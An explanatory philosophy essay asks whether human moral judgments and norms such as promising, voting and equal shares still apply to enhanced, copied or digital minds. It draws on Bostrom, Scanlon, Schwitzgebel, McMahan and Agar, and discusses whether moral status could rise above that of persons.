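# Whether Human Moral Judgments Carry Over to Enhanced Minds, and Whether Pointers to Values Can Connect Them

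## What does it mean for a moral judgment to carry over to another kind of mind?

A moral judgment is a judgment that something is right, wrong, good, bad, owed or permitted. People make such judgments using human concepts, emotions and reasoning, and mostly about one another. Technology might one day produce an enhanced mind, one that began as human or descends from human minds but has capacities far outside the human range. Would it still be wrong for such a mind to lie or break a promise, and would the question even make sense to it?

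These questions belong to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Much of the writing on radical enhancement comes from transhumanism, a loosely defined movement. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) describes its members as people who see human nature as unfinished and want to use technology to go beyond its limits. The standard positions in metaethics developed largely from arguments about humans and their disagreements, so it takes some work to see what those positions imply for minds unlike ours.

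### A promise, and three changes to the person who made it

Mara promises to help her friend Tom move house on Saturday afternoon. On Friday, someone offers her a little money to spend that time on something else. She declines because she believes it is wrong to break a promise to a friend for a small gain.

Now suppose that Mara's mind changes in three stages while Tom's stays the same. First, she begins to think a thousand times faster and remember everything she reads. Then she acquires concepts that no unenhanced human can learn. Finally, her emotions change, and she becomes able to copy herself and merge with other minds.

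Does her judgment about promises carry over? That could mean any of four things:

1. Is the judgment still true?
2. Does it still bind her? (A norm binds a mind if that mind has reason to follow it, whether or not it wants to.)
3. Is it still intelligible to her? (She must grasp what it says and why someone would hold it.)
4. Does it still move her to act?

On Friday, before any of this happens, Mara would answer yes to all four questions. After the enhancements, the answers can differ.

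If Mara thinks a thousand times faster than she used to and the move lasts five hours, she gets through 5,000 hours of thought, or nearly seven months, while she carries boxes. She still understands her old judgment and likes Tom as much as ever. But a free afternoon used to be a small gain for her and is now an enormous one, so the judgment may be as true as before and not apply to Saturday. Harman (1978) illustrates the general point with traffic. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, yet both duties may follow from one principle, that people should drive on the side that law and custom designate. The change in Mara's duties when her mind changes is therefore weak evidence that the moral truth has changed for her.

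Mara's new concepts let her sort situations in ways that Tom cannot follow. She may decide that "promise" lumps together things she now sees as different, much as an adult notices that a child's "that's mine" doesn't distinguish between owning something, borrowing it and getting to it first. She still understands the old judgment, but she may think it false, or true only as a rough guide. Even after she stops believing it, it may still motivate her, because a lifetime of keeping her word could leave her uneasy whenever she breaks it.

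Tom has the opposite problem, since he cannot make sense of Mara's reasons. Bostrom compares humans facing such a mind to chimpanzees, who lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships. He attributes this limit to a shortage of brainpower, like our inability to visualise a 200-dimensional hypersphere. He does not assume that enhanced minds would have concepts that no finite sentence of a human language could express. Tom likewise lacks the brainpower to grasp Mara's new concepts.

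Once her emotions have changed, Mara may remember the promise, agree that breaking it would be wrong, and feel nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) begins its account of the dispute with motivation internalism, the view that a person sincerely makes a moral claim only if it motivates her to some degree. An internalist would suspect that the unmoved Mara is either insincere or no longer understands the word "wrong". Opponents reply that a person can be so depressed, weak-willed or evil that a judgment she sincerely makes doesn't move her. Many of them still hold that Mara has a reason to help Tom, and that she is perhaps irrational if it doesn't move her, so the promise binds her even when she feels nothing. Depressed people exist, and if the opponents describe them correctly, some humans already make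 moral judgments that don't motivate them. Enhancement would only widen this gap between judgment and motivation.

Copying and merging raise a different difficulty. If Mara is copied after promising to help Tom on Saturday, two Maras will remember the promise, but Tom needs only one helper. If one of them then merges with a stranger, the resulting mind will remember both making the promise and never having met Tom. It may still be wrong to break promises, but if nobody turns up, it is unclear who has broken one. Bostrom raises the underlying doubt that a being radically different from a human might not be the same person as the human it came from. He thinks that adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them does, so long as her most important memories, activities and feelings survive. It is hard to say whether a merger counts as adding capacities or removing them.

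### What Bostrom means by "posthuman"

The usual word for what Mara becomes is "posthuman", which authors use in very different senses. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) gives the definition that best suits this question. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technological means. Bostrom lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as those for understanding music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to situations and other people.

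Under Bostrom's definition, one such capacity is enough to make someone posthuman. Mara qualifies as soon as her thinking speeds up, but so does a man who stays fit for three hundred years with an ordinary mind and ordinary opinions about promises. We therefore can't infer from the word "posthuman" alone whether human moral judgments carry over to someone. "Enhanced mind" is a narrower term because it requires a changed mind with a human origin, and Bostrom's definition does not mention origins.

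### Who is judging whom

So far we have asked what becomes of Mara's own judgment, but she and Tom also judge each other. If Mara, with her new emotions, lets Tom down on Saturday and he thinks she has wronged him, he is making a human judgment about an enhanced mind. If Tom instead breaks his word to his sister and Mara considers whether he did wrong, she might judge him using concepts he cannot acquire.

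The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes appraiser relativism, which holds that the standards that count are those of the person making the judgment, from agent relativism, which holds that they are those of the person being judged. An appraiser relativist would let Tom judge Mara by human standards and let Mara judge Tom by hers. An agent relativist would have Tom judge Mara by her own standards and Mara judge Tom by human ones. The question needs care even if relativism is false, because Tom's judgment that Mara wronged him could be true and leave her indifferent, and her judgment of him could be true even if he could never see why.

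Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right. Bostrom distinguishes it from the value of a life, by which he means how well the life goes for the person living it. He assumes for the sake of argument that human and posthuman persons have equal moral status. On that assumption, Mara might have a far better life than Tom without her interests counting for more than his.

### What four positions in metaethics lead one to expect

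Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Error theorists accept the first claim but deny the second, so for them Mara's judgment had no truth to carry over. If Mara's judgment was true on Friday, a realist will normally say that no change in her opinion can make it false. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, observes that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way. So when the later Mara disagrees with the earlier one, at least one of them is mistaken, unless they mean different things by their moral terms. Realists often attribute moral disagreement to ignorance of ordinary facts or to distortion by emotions and interests. The later Mara is better informed about ordinary facts, but it is harder to tell whether her altered emotions removed a distortion or introduced one.

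Moral judgments may not carry over to another kind of mind even if moral realism is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, hardly anyone doubts that the moral status of an action usually depends in some way on mental facts, such as the intention behind it or the pain that follows. A realist can therefore expect many particular duties to change when minds change. Aristotelian realists such as Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse also ground value and virtue in human nature and human flourishing. If they are right, it is a fact that Mara should have kept her promise on Friday, but it is an open question what follows for a being who no longer flourishes in the human way.

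Expressivists think that "breaking that promise would be wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. One can show dislike of a play by saying that one dislikes it or by hissing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses this contrast to explain how expressing disapproval differs from reporting it. If Mara's judgment were a report on her own feelings, it would become false when those feelings went, but expressivists deny that it is such a report. Simon Blackburn, who calls his version of the view quasi-realism, wants to earn the right to talk much as realists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of such talk is that stealing would remain wrong whatever anyone thought of it. On Friday, Mara can likewise condemn promise-breaking by her future self, even if that future self approves of it.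 But her future self can express approval just as sincerely, and expressivism offers no moral fact, of the robust kind that realists believe in, to settle their disagreement. An expressivist should expect Mara to keep making the judgment only as long as she keeps the attitude behind it, so the change in her emotions is the one that matters most here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions. Different versions of the view have very different implications for Mara. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that certain principles are part of what it is to be a rational agent, so they bind every rational being, including Mara for as long as she acts for reasons. Onora O'Neill reaches similar principles from weaker assumptions.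 She starts with a plurality of finite agents who depend on each other and whose actions nothing has coordinated in advance. That description may fit Mara less well once she can merge with the minds around her. Sharon Street, who draws more on Hume, makes normative truth relative to each agent's practical standpoint. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who values other people's suffering above all, would have reason to torture. On her view, whether the enhanced Mara has reason to keep faith with friends depends on whether her evaluative starting points still support it. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) argues that Street's view is a form of relativism, and if so, her view and relativism should have the same implications for Mara.

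Metaethical relativists say that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. On their view, whether Mara's judgment carries over should therefore depend on whom she lives among. If she goes on living among Tom and his friends, it may stay true for her because they share practices. If she and others like her form their own society, it may be true for humans and false for them, with neither side mistaken. Gilbert Harman adds that, in one central use of "ought", judging that someone ought to do something implies that she has motivating reasons to do it. He thinks people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly entered into an agreement. If Mara's new motives took her outside the agreement, Tom could no longer properly say, in this sense, that she ought to have come.

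Some relativists expect differences deeper than disagreement. David Velleman claims that different communities construct different types of action for their members to perform. Carol Rovane claims that moral worlds can be so insulated from one another that teaching across them might not be possible. In a society of minds that merge at will, promising might not exist as a type of action. Its members would then neither accept nor reject Mara's old judgment. Two separate questions are whether they could still understand it, as historians understand vanished customs, and what an enhanced speaker would mean by the word "wrong".

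### Arguing from imagined minds

No radically enhanced mind exists to interview or observe, so philosophers rely on stories like Mara's. Bostrom tells one in which the reader is gradually enhanced. Early on, you concentrate better, recall names when you need them and feel a deeper warmth for the people you love, all within the natural human range. Later you celebrate your 170th birthday, make art in forms you invented, and use a language descended from English to discuss thoughts that unaugmented humans could not think. He concedes that our ability to imagine such a life concretely fades beyond that point, but he hopes the earlier stages are enough to make it plausible that becoming posthuman could be good for us.

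Such stories can show that two questions are distinct, because one coherent case is enough. If Mara could understand her promise and remain unmoved by it, then understanding and being moved are different things, whether or not anyone like Mara ever exists. But the stories are poor at prediction, because the author chooses what the characters value. The 170-year-old in Bostrom's story is always ready to feel with those who suffer misfortune, and works in a large voluntary organisation to reduce the suffering of wild animals, because Bostrom gave the character these attractive values. Another author could describe the same birthday, with the same memory and the same new arts, but make the character bored by other people's misfortunes. This does not undermine Bostrom's thesis, which is only that some posthuman ways of living would be very good. But the story cannot support the stronger claim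 that human values will last through enhancement.

Mara's new concepts raise a further problem, because no human author can say what they are. The story can identify them only indirectly, as the concepts she would have after a certain change. A value pointer likewise picks out a value by its relation to a person, a process or some examples, without stating the value's content. Readers also respond to the story with unenhanced minds, and part of the dispute is how far such minds can be trusted about cases like this.

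Ordinary human change gives some firmer evidence that moral judgments can carry over. Children grow up, acquire new concepts and feelings, and commonly still believe in keeping promises. Bostrom says that education can radically transform a person's intellectual life without ending the person. But children grow up among people who make promises and resent it when others break them, and Mara may not have such company after merging with a crowd of strangers.

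## Which human norms depend on facts about human minds?

Many moral rules come from applying a general principle to creatures with particular features. Similarly, a doctor gives a toddler less medicine than an adult, but both doses are meant to relieve pain without doing harm. A basic moral principle is one that doesn't get its authority from any further principle, and a derived rule is what a basic principle requires under certain conditions. If the usual rules about promises assume that the promiser stays one person, then Mara's copying and merging may undermine those rules without affecting the basic principles they derive from.

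T. M. Scanlon develops this idea as "parametric universalism" in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, the same principles hold for everyone but yield different duties in different circumstances, which serve as parameters, like the patient's weight. Harman's drivers in England and France are a simple case. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998) distinguishes the idea that ethical principles hold for everybody from the idea that they prescribe the same obligations and rights for everybody. A parametric universalist can accept the first idea and still expect Mara's duties to differ from Tom's. The encyclopedia also notes that people can disagree about which beings count as "everybody".

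Parametric universalism is not relativism. For a relativist, as Kagan explains in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, whether you may kill in self-defence depends on what your society's code permits. A parametric universalist can also hold that customs matter, but only because some principle that no society invented gives them weight. Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, describes a similar view, which he calls "absolutist relativism" because it traces the variation to a few minimal absolute principles.

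Scanlon's basic test for moral principles depends on facts about minds. As Everson reports in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (2007), Scanlon thinks moral reasoning aims at principles that nobody who shares that aim could reasonably reject. Adams, in *Scanlon's Contractualism* (2001), points out that the grounds for rejecting a principle have to be generic. They must come from a position that anyone might occupy, such as having relied on someone's promise, and not from one individual's peculiar tastes. But how bad a position is depends on what sort of creature occupies it. If Tom had a hundred copies of himself to carry his furniture, he would have much less reason to object to a principle that let Mara stay at home.

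The facts can even remove a duty. *Maxim and Principle Contractualism* describes Vindictive World, where charities are malevolent and money for poverty relief does more harm than good. If we apply a version of Scanlon's test to a person's own settled policies, well-off people there have no duty to give, although the test is the same one we would apply in our world.

### What some familiar norms assume

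Promising and punishment both depend on one continuous person, who makes the promise or commits the crime and is still around to keep the promise or be punished. Suppose Mara steals a painting on Monday and copies herself on Tuesday, so that both Maras remember the theft. If a court jails both for a year, it imposes two years of prison for one theft. If it jails only one, someone with an equal memory of the crime goes free. The court could instead jail each for six months, but that may be too short to deter anyone.

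Fast thinking makes prison sentences ambiguous even without copies. If Mara thinks a thousand times faster than Tom, a year in prison feels to her like a thousand years. If the court gives her one subjective year, she is out in under nine hours. For humans, a one-year sentence punishes the offender for a year and protects the public for a year, so nobody has had to decide whether it means a year of punishment or a year of protection. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, raises the same problem for artificial minds that live a thousand subjective years in a day. He adds that minds whose memories and values shift radically would disrupt how people hold one another accountable.

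Privacy norms depend on the fact that people share their thoughts only when they choose to. In 1975 Scanlon traced the various rights to privacy to an interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. Course notes from Pomona College explain that on his account convention defines the zones in which people are free from intrusion, so the zones can vary between societies. No society has needed a convention against reading other people's thoughts, because people can't read them. Enhanced minds that could read each other might have to invent one, perhaps putting dreams and half-formed opinions off limits. A mind that had always shared its thoughts might have no interest in keeping others out, in which case Scanlon's principle would still hold but wouldn't require others to stay out.

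### A thousand voters and 1,001 copies

Voting depends on people being unable to copy themselves at will. Suppose Mara's town has 1,000 voters, including her, and she makes 999 copies of herself the week before an election. Her share of the vote rises from 0.1% to just over 50%, so she can pass any measure even if the other 999 voters oppose it. The laws she alone chose would remain in force even if the copies merged back into one person the following week.

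Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, call a being like this a "fission-fusion monster". In their example, it splits into a million individuals on 1 November, and each applies for unemployment benefits. The next day they all vote for the same candidate, and the day after that they merge into one individual.

The principle behind "one person, one vote" might be that everyone who has to live under the laws should have an equal say in them. It might also be that nobody should be able to increase her own say at will, by paying or otherwise. Among humans these principles support the same rule, because voters can't create other voters on demand. A couple who want more votes for their party can have children, but they must wait about eighteen years and the children may vote for the other side. Once Mara can copy herself, the two principles conflict.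 If the copies are persons, the first principle gives her group 1,002 votes, while the second gives them one vote between them.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, mention a rule under which someone who duplicates herself must share her voting power with the duplicates. Each Mara would then have 1/1,002 of a vote, and the group would again have 0.1% of the total vote. This seems right a week after the copying, when 1,002 ballots would express one person's opinion, but wrong twenty years later if a copy who has moved across town, married and come to despise the original Mara's politics still has about a thousandth of Tom's voting power.

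Schwitzgebel imagines a mind that divides into a thousand, 200 of whom go on to lead separate lives. If all thousand have to split one share, those 200 will be poor and underrepresented unless they merge back into the group, and merging might be like dying for someone who has become a separate individual. Giving each copy a full share is no better, because the mind could then take most of the resources by dividing.

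A more promising rule would give each copy a small fraction of a vote at first and increase it to a full vote as she lives apart from the others. At first this respects the principle against increasing one's own say, and later it respects the principle of an equal say. But if the copies still agree about everything once they have full votes, the rule will only have delayed Mara's win by 1,002 to 999. So the town would also need to limit how many copies anyone can make.

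Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by asking what humans would do with similar powers. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond for the child's upkeep or by issuing permits under a quota. They argue that if these rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce that fast, they may also be acceptable for digital minds that can. So both principles behind "one person, one vote" can still hold despite Mara's copying, but the rule now works only alongside a restriction on making new voters. Humans have mostly managed without that restriction, and many would regard it as a serious loss of liberty.

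### Minds that get more out of resources

Equal shares are a sensible default among humans partly because a meal or a month's rent does roughly as much good for one person as for another. Where it doesn't, as when a disability makes an ordinary life expensive, many societies adjust the shares. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose.

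"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more well-being from resources than humans do. Some depend on a particular theory of well-being. If well-being is getting what you want, for example, one could build a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, a desire that is already satisfied. Others depend on biology. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, and no single meal or mating offers a comparable gain in so short a time. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, but a designer of digital minds need not copy that imbalance.

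The energy efficiency of digital minds matters more for the argument than these exotic possibilities because it requires so few assumptions. If, as Shulman and Bostrom suppose, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the digital minds would get 120 times as much life from the same energy. Anyone who thinks such minds count morally and cares about using scarce resources efficiently has to take that seriously, even if they dismiss the example of the mind with the fourteen stars.

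Suppose a basic income fund pays 1,000 people one unit each, and a human needs half a unit to survive. Then 9,000 digital minds arrive, each of which can live on a hundredth of a unit. An equal stipend is now a tenth of a unit, so the humans starve while the digital minds get ten times what they need. Distributing the money so that everyone benefits equally would keep the humans from starving for as long as the fund could afford it. But if the fund can't support everyone and the money goes wherever it keeps the most recipients alive, nearly all of it goes to the digital minds. "Treat everyone equally" was a workable instruction when the fund paid only humans, but now someone has to decide what everyone should have equal amounts of.

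Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They don't conclude that humans should hand everything over. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being should find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, provided that digital minds create enormous wealth. Unless total wealth grows at least ten-thousandfold, a 0.01% share leaves humans with less than they have today. But Shulman and Bostrom expect growth of many orders of magnitude, and if they are right, the split is good for both sides.

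Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the harder problem is keeping such a bargain in place once humans are outnumbered. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. This raises a problem for another human norm, that people may waive their claims by consenting. When Tom agrees to let Mara off her promise, his agreement counts for something partly because Mara didn't design him to agree. Shulman and Bostrom compare their suggestion to genetically engineering children to respect their parents, which many people would find objectionable. They reply that the builder of a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and that a well-built mind need not have buried desires that conflict with the engineered preference. This addresses the worry that the mind would be secretly miserable. But consent normally provides some independent evidence that an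 arrangement is fair to the person consenting, and their reply doesn't restore that evidence.

### Intuitions formed among one kind of person

Schwitzgebel and Garza give a reason to distrust the judgments about fairness that we have been relying on in these cases. Intuitive physics works well for picking berries and throwing stones, but goes badly wrong about very small or very fast things. They point out that intuitive ethics developed when humans were the only creatures around with human-level reasoning and differed from one another only within certain limits. It would not be surprising if our intuitions about utility monsters and minds that merge were wrong, contradictory or unstable.

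Physicists can correct their intuitions with well-founded theories. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that ethics has theories as well founded, because people choose between ethical theories partly by consulting the intuitions those theories would correct. Under a simple utilitarian theory, for example, we should give all our cookies to the utility monster. Most philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theory. But if we can't trust human judgment about utility monsters, perhaps the theory is right and we are too attached to old ways of thinking to see it.

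In his 2023 paper, Schwitzgebel also explains why ordinary life never forced people to settle these questions. Humans appear to exceed every other animal on Earth in the richness of their pleasures and pains, in rationality, and in achievements such as friendship and art. Because these have always come together, nobody has had to decide which matters most. A new kind of mind might have one without the others. Schwitzgebel is somewhat hopeful that ethics might adapt to unfamiliar cases, because physics did, but he expects the process to be difficult and probably tragic.

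The comparison with physics is helpful but limited. Physicists learned from experiments that their intuitions failed, but no experiment will show that Mara's copies deserve a full vote. In ethics, the clearest sign of failure is that our judgments about a case contradict each other, as they do about Mara's copies, and we can't tell from the contradiction which judgment to give up. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring about ordinary cases. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to build bridges, and Tom can go on trusting his judgment that his brother shouldn't lie to him.

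### Do only the derived rules fail?

A parametric universalist has a good reply to these cases. "One person, one vote", equal stipends and one-year sentences are derived rules, and the view predicts that derived rules will change when the facts do, while the basic principles stay the same.

For much of ethics this reply seems right. We can see that Mara's sentence should take account of how fast she thinks without revising any basic principle. But to apply the reply in practice, we have to know what the basic principles are, and we often can't learn them from human experience. An equal say for everyone and a ban on increasing one's own say both support the same voting rule among humans, so two centuries of successful elections are equally good evidence for either. To find out which is more basic, we need a case where they conflict. Mara's copies are such a case, but our judgments about them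 are the ones that Schwitzgebel and Garza tell us not to trust.

Some basic principles also contain assumptions about minds. Scanlon's test depends on what *someone* could reasonably reject, and it handles copies better than one might expect. Adams notes that Scanlon resists adding up different people's reasons for rejecting a principle, and the reasons themselves attach to positions. So Mara shouldn't be able to strengthen a complaint by making a thousand copies of herself who all repeat it. But suppose the town proposes a law that requires copies to merge after a year. A copy can object that the law ends her life as a separate person, while the merged mind remembers everything and may have no complaint. To apply the test, we first have to know whether the copy and the merged mind are one party or two, which the test itself doesn't settle.

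A utilitarian avoids this problem, since on the simplest utilitarian view it doesn't matter how well-being is divided among individuals. But the utilitarian then has to deal with super-beneficiaries. Giving every rational being equal status, however much it benefits, would block their claims, though Schwitzgebel and Garza observe that this brings back the fission-fusion monster, because equal status requires counting individuals. So derived rules don't account for all the difficulties of either theory.

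### Knowing principles without the doubtful intuitions

It would help if we could know some basic principles without relying on intuitions about strange cases. Kant thought we can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, the Kantian tradition holds that we must be able to know the ultimate principle of morality a priori, without depending on experience. In one of Kant's formulations, the principle is to act only on policies that you could also will as a universal law.

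Mara's policy is to copy herself in order to win elections. If all 1,000 voters made 1,001 copies each, as she did, there would be 1,002,000 voters, and each original voter's group would again have 0.1% of the vote. The policy works only if other people don't adopt it, so she can't consistently will it as a universal law, as Kant's principle requires. A strength of this argument is that it doesn't depend on how copies seem to us. But it rules out only her reason for copying and doesn't settle the voting rule. If she had made the copies because she was lonely, she would not have been acting on that policy, and the town would still have to decide how many votes to give them. Philosophers also dispute whether Kant's principle binds every mind that can reason.

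Contractualists like Scanlon claim less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that on their view one can't demonstrate what is reasonable from outside the moral point of view. If so, someone who applies Scanlon's test to Mara's copies has to use moral judgment to decide which objections are reasonable, and that judgment was formed among humans.

Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest a partial solution. Perhaps what makes an action right is just that ordinary people would tend to regard it as right if they considered it carefully enough, much as, on one view of colour, what makes something brown is that it looks brown to ordinary people in normal light. Careful human judgment then couldn't be too far wrong, but the answer may depend on how people's reactions develop. One society might give merging minds a full set of votes and another might not, and each might settle into a coherent morality.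 Schwitzgebel and Garza think some moral facts would still constrain every society, such as that it would be a disaster to create large numbers of artificial minds as self-aware as we are, and as capable of joy and suffering, in order to torture, enslave and kill them for trivial reasons. That seems plainly true, but it concerns minds very much like ours, so it gives little help with minds that are different.

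Shulman and Bostrom's method of asking what we would accept for humans with the same powers also relies on human intuitions. But it uses them more carefully, because it changes one fact at a time and leaves the rest of human life as it is. Although we have no experience of people who can copy themselves, we can draw on our plentiful experience of people trying to gain unfair advantages in elections.

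Some moral intuitions also depend less than others on facts about human minds. The judgment that agony is bad for whoever is in it doesn't depend on how many copies of that person there are or how fast she thinks, so the cases in this debate give us little reason to doubt it. But the judgment that each person should have one vote and an equal share depends on being able to count people, which Mara's neighbours may not be able to do after a few rounds of copying and merging.

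## Would enhanced minds owe unenhanced people what people owe one another?

Copying makes it hard to say how many people live in Mara's town, but some norms might fail even if everyone agreed on the count. Suppose Mara and the other enhanced minds catch a brain disease that unenhanced people never get. They could find a cure by experimenting on Tom's brain, which would kill him. Among humans this would be plainly wrong, because nobody may sacrifice a person just to benefit others. Yet humans run lethal experiments on monkeys to study human diseases, and defenders usually say that monkeys have a lower moral status than humans. Could Mara justify killing Tom by saying that unenhanced people have a lower moral status than enhanced minds?

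Bostrom simply assumed that she couldn't, but the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues for that view.

### Does status rise with capacity?

On a scalar view, a being's status rises with some capacity, such as the capacity to reason. On a threshold view, every being with enough of the capacity has the same status, however far above the minimum it is. Wealth is scalar because each extra pound makes you slightly richer. The right to vote works like a threshold because an 80-year-old gets no more votes than a 20-year-old.

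Mental capacities seem relevant to moral status. McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, recalls asking his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than one of the squirrels outside the window. They always mentioned higher psychological capacities, such as self-consciousness and planning for the future. But if moral status rose with these capacities, the cleverer students would count for more than their classmates, and almost nobody believes that. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, similarly points out that we don't think emotionally volatile people, who feel more joy and suffering, deserve more consideration than calm people.

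Buchanan therefore prefers a threshold. For him, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer for its own conduct. Under his "moral equality assumption", all persons have the same moral status. Improving someone's practical reasoning would then presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status". If he is right, Mara and Tom owe each other the same things.

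Agar (2013), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues that the equality we observe among humans doesn't establish Buchanan's conclusion. He uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement raises a being's moral status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to the entry test at a language school. Students in the intermediate class get the same lessons even though their Spanish varies considerably, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Perhaps every human who has ever lived belongs in the intermediate class. We would see equality among humans under either kind of threshold, so we can infer little from it about Mara's status.

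Equal status also allows unequal treatment. Schwitzgebel notes that utilitarians can give humans and mice equal standing in principle and still put humans first, because humans can have richer experiences. Super-beneficiaries could take priority over Tom in the same way.

### Could anyone be more inviolable than a person?

Buchanan holds that persons are inviolable, and it is hard to see how Mara could have a higher status than that. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that hardly anyone believes persons are strictly inviolable. Most people would allow the killing of one innocent person if that were the only way to prevent the murder of a very large number. He also thinks absolute prohibitions are arbitrary. If torture is always wrong, there must be a mildest act of torture and a very slightly milder act that isn't torture. Preventing a great catastrophe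 could justify the slightly milder act, but preventing even a vastly greater one could not justify the mildest torture.

If inviolability comes in degrees, some beings could have more of it than we do. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", who live longer than we do, are capable of greater well-being, and have psychological capacities that exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose we may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about a thousand others from wrongful killing. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 supra-persons, or perhaps 900, would be enough to justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

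McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about merely having more of our existing capacities. But capacities can combine to produce new ones, as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from simpler capacities found in animals. Supra-persons might have the robust free will that people have long believed they have but may lack. Or they might have something better than empathy, such as the ability to experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view.

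The decisive capacity might also be one we can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel thinks people can resist this possibility if they hold that moral standing depends on only one thing, such as pleasure. People who think several capacities matter have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing. But denying that supra-persons could outrank us also raises a problem. Most people think that humans with the most severe cognitive disabilities have the same status as Tom, even if their capacities are no greater than a chimpanzee's. If supra-persons have that status too, then the gap in capacity between them and those humans makes no difference to status, though it is more than twice as wide as the gap between Tom and a chimpanzee. We would then have to explain why Tom outranks the chimpanzee.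 It isn't clear that his being human explains it, because supra-persons might be a new species and claim a higher status on that ground.

### Agar's argument against creating higher beings

Agar calls beings with a higher status than persons "post-persons" and calls the rest of us "mere persons". His argument is separate from the case he makes elsewhere about what is good for humans, and it has three steps:

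1. Enough cognitive enhancement would probably create post-persons.
2. Post-persons would be justified in sacrificing mere persons for large benefits, as well as in emergencies.
3. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so it is wrong to risk creating them.

Buchanan finds higher moral statuses unconvincing partly because nobody can say what would qualify a being for one. Agar replies that we should expect this if the qualification is a cognitive capacity. Someone who really understands Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete can reproduce its key steps. Likewise, anyone who really understood how post-persons reason could reason that way too, however haltingly, and would already be a post-person. He thinks we should defer to minds that can reason that way, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1, even though this still seems absurd to him.

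Agar predicts what such minds would conclude by counting the levels of moral status that many philosophers already recognise. Rocks have none, sentient animals have some and persons have more. Since the things we know fall into three levels and practical reasoning has no upper limit, he expects a fourth. He compares this to inferring that intelligent life exists on other planets because it exists on ours, and considers his inference stronger because it starts from three cases rather than one.

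Michael Hauskeller answers that "moral status" is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks have zero status because they can't feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt them. If he is right, we can't predict a higher level of status by counting the levels below it. We need to find a further difference in capacity and see whether it matters, and Agar says that we couldn't understand the one he has in mind. Hauskeller's point is a good reply to Agar's induction, but it doesn't show that there is no such difference. *The perils of post-persons* argues that post-persons are easier to conceive of than Agar suggests, and we can at least describe McMahan's mind-sharing supra-persons.

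The next question is what a higher status would permit. Agar distinguishes "supreme emergencies", in which a sacrifice prevents great harm, from "supreme opportunities", in which it produces a great benefit. He thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few nuclear plant workers to stop their reactor from destroying a town. But doctors may not kill patients for research, even if the research would benefit many people. If persons have this protection because they can reason practically, Tom keeps it when Mara arrives, but if they have it because nobody else involved has a higher status, he loses it.

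Agar favours the explanation in which Tom loses it, because we already seem to be permitted to sacrifice beings of lower status to benefit others. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to help humans. But on Buchanan's account, carrots and monkeys also lack practical reason, so these examples fit both. To decide between the explanations, we would need a case in which one reasoning being outranks another, and nobody has encountered such a case. Many people also believe it is wrong to experiment on monkeys, and if they are right, that example doesn't support Agar's conclusion.

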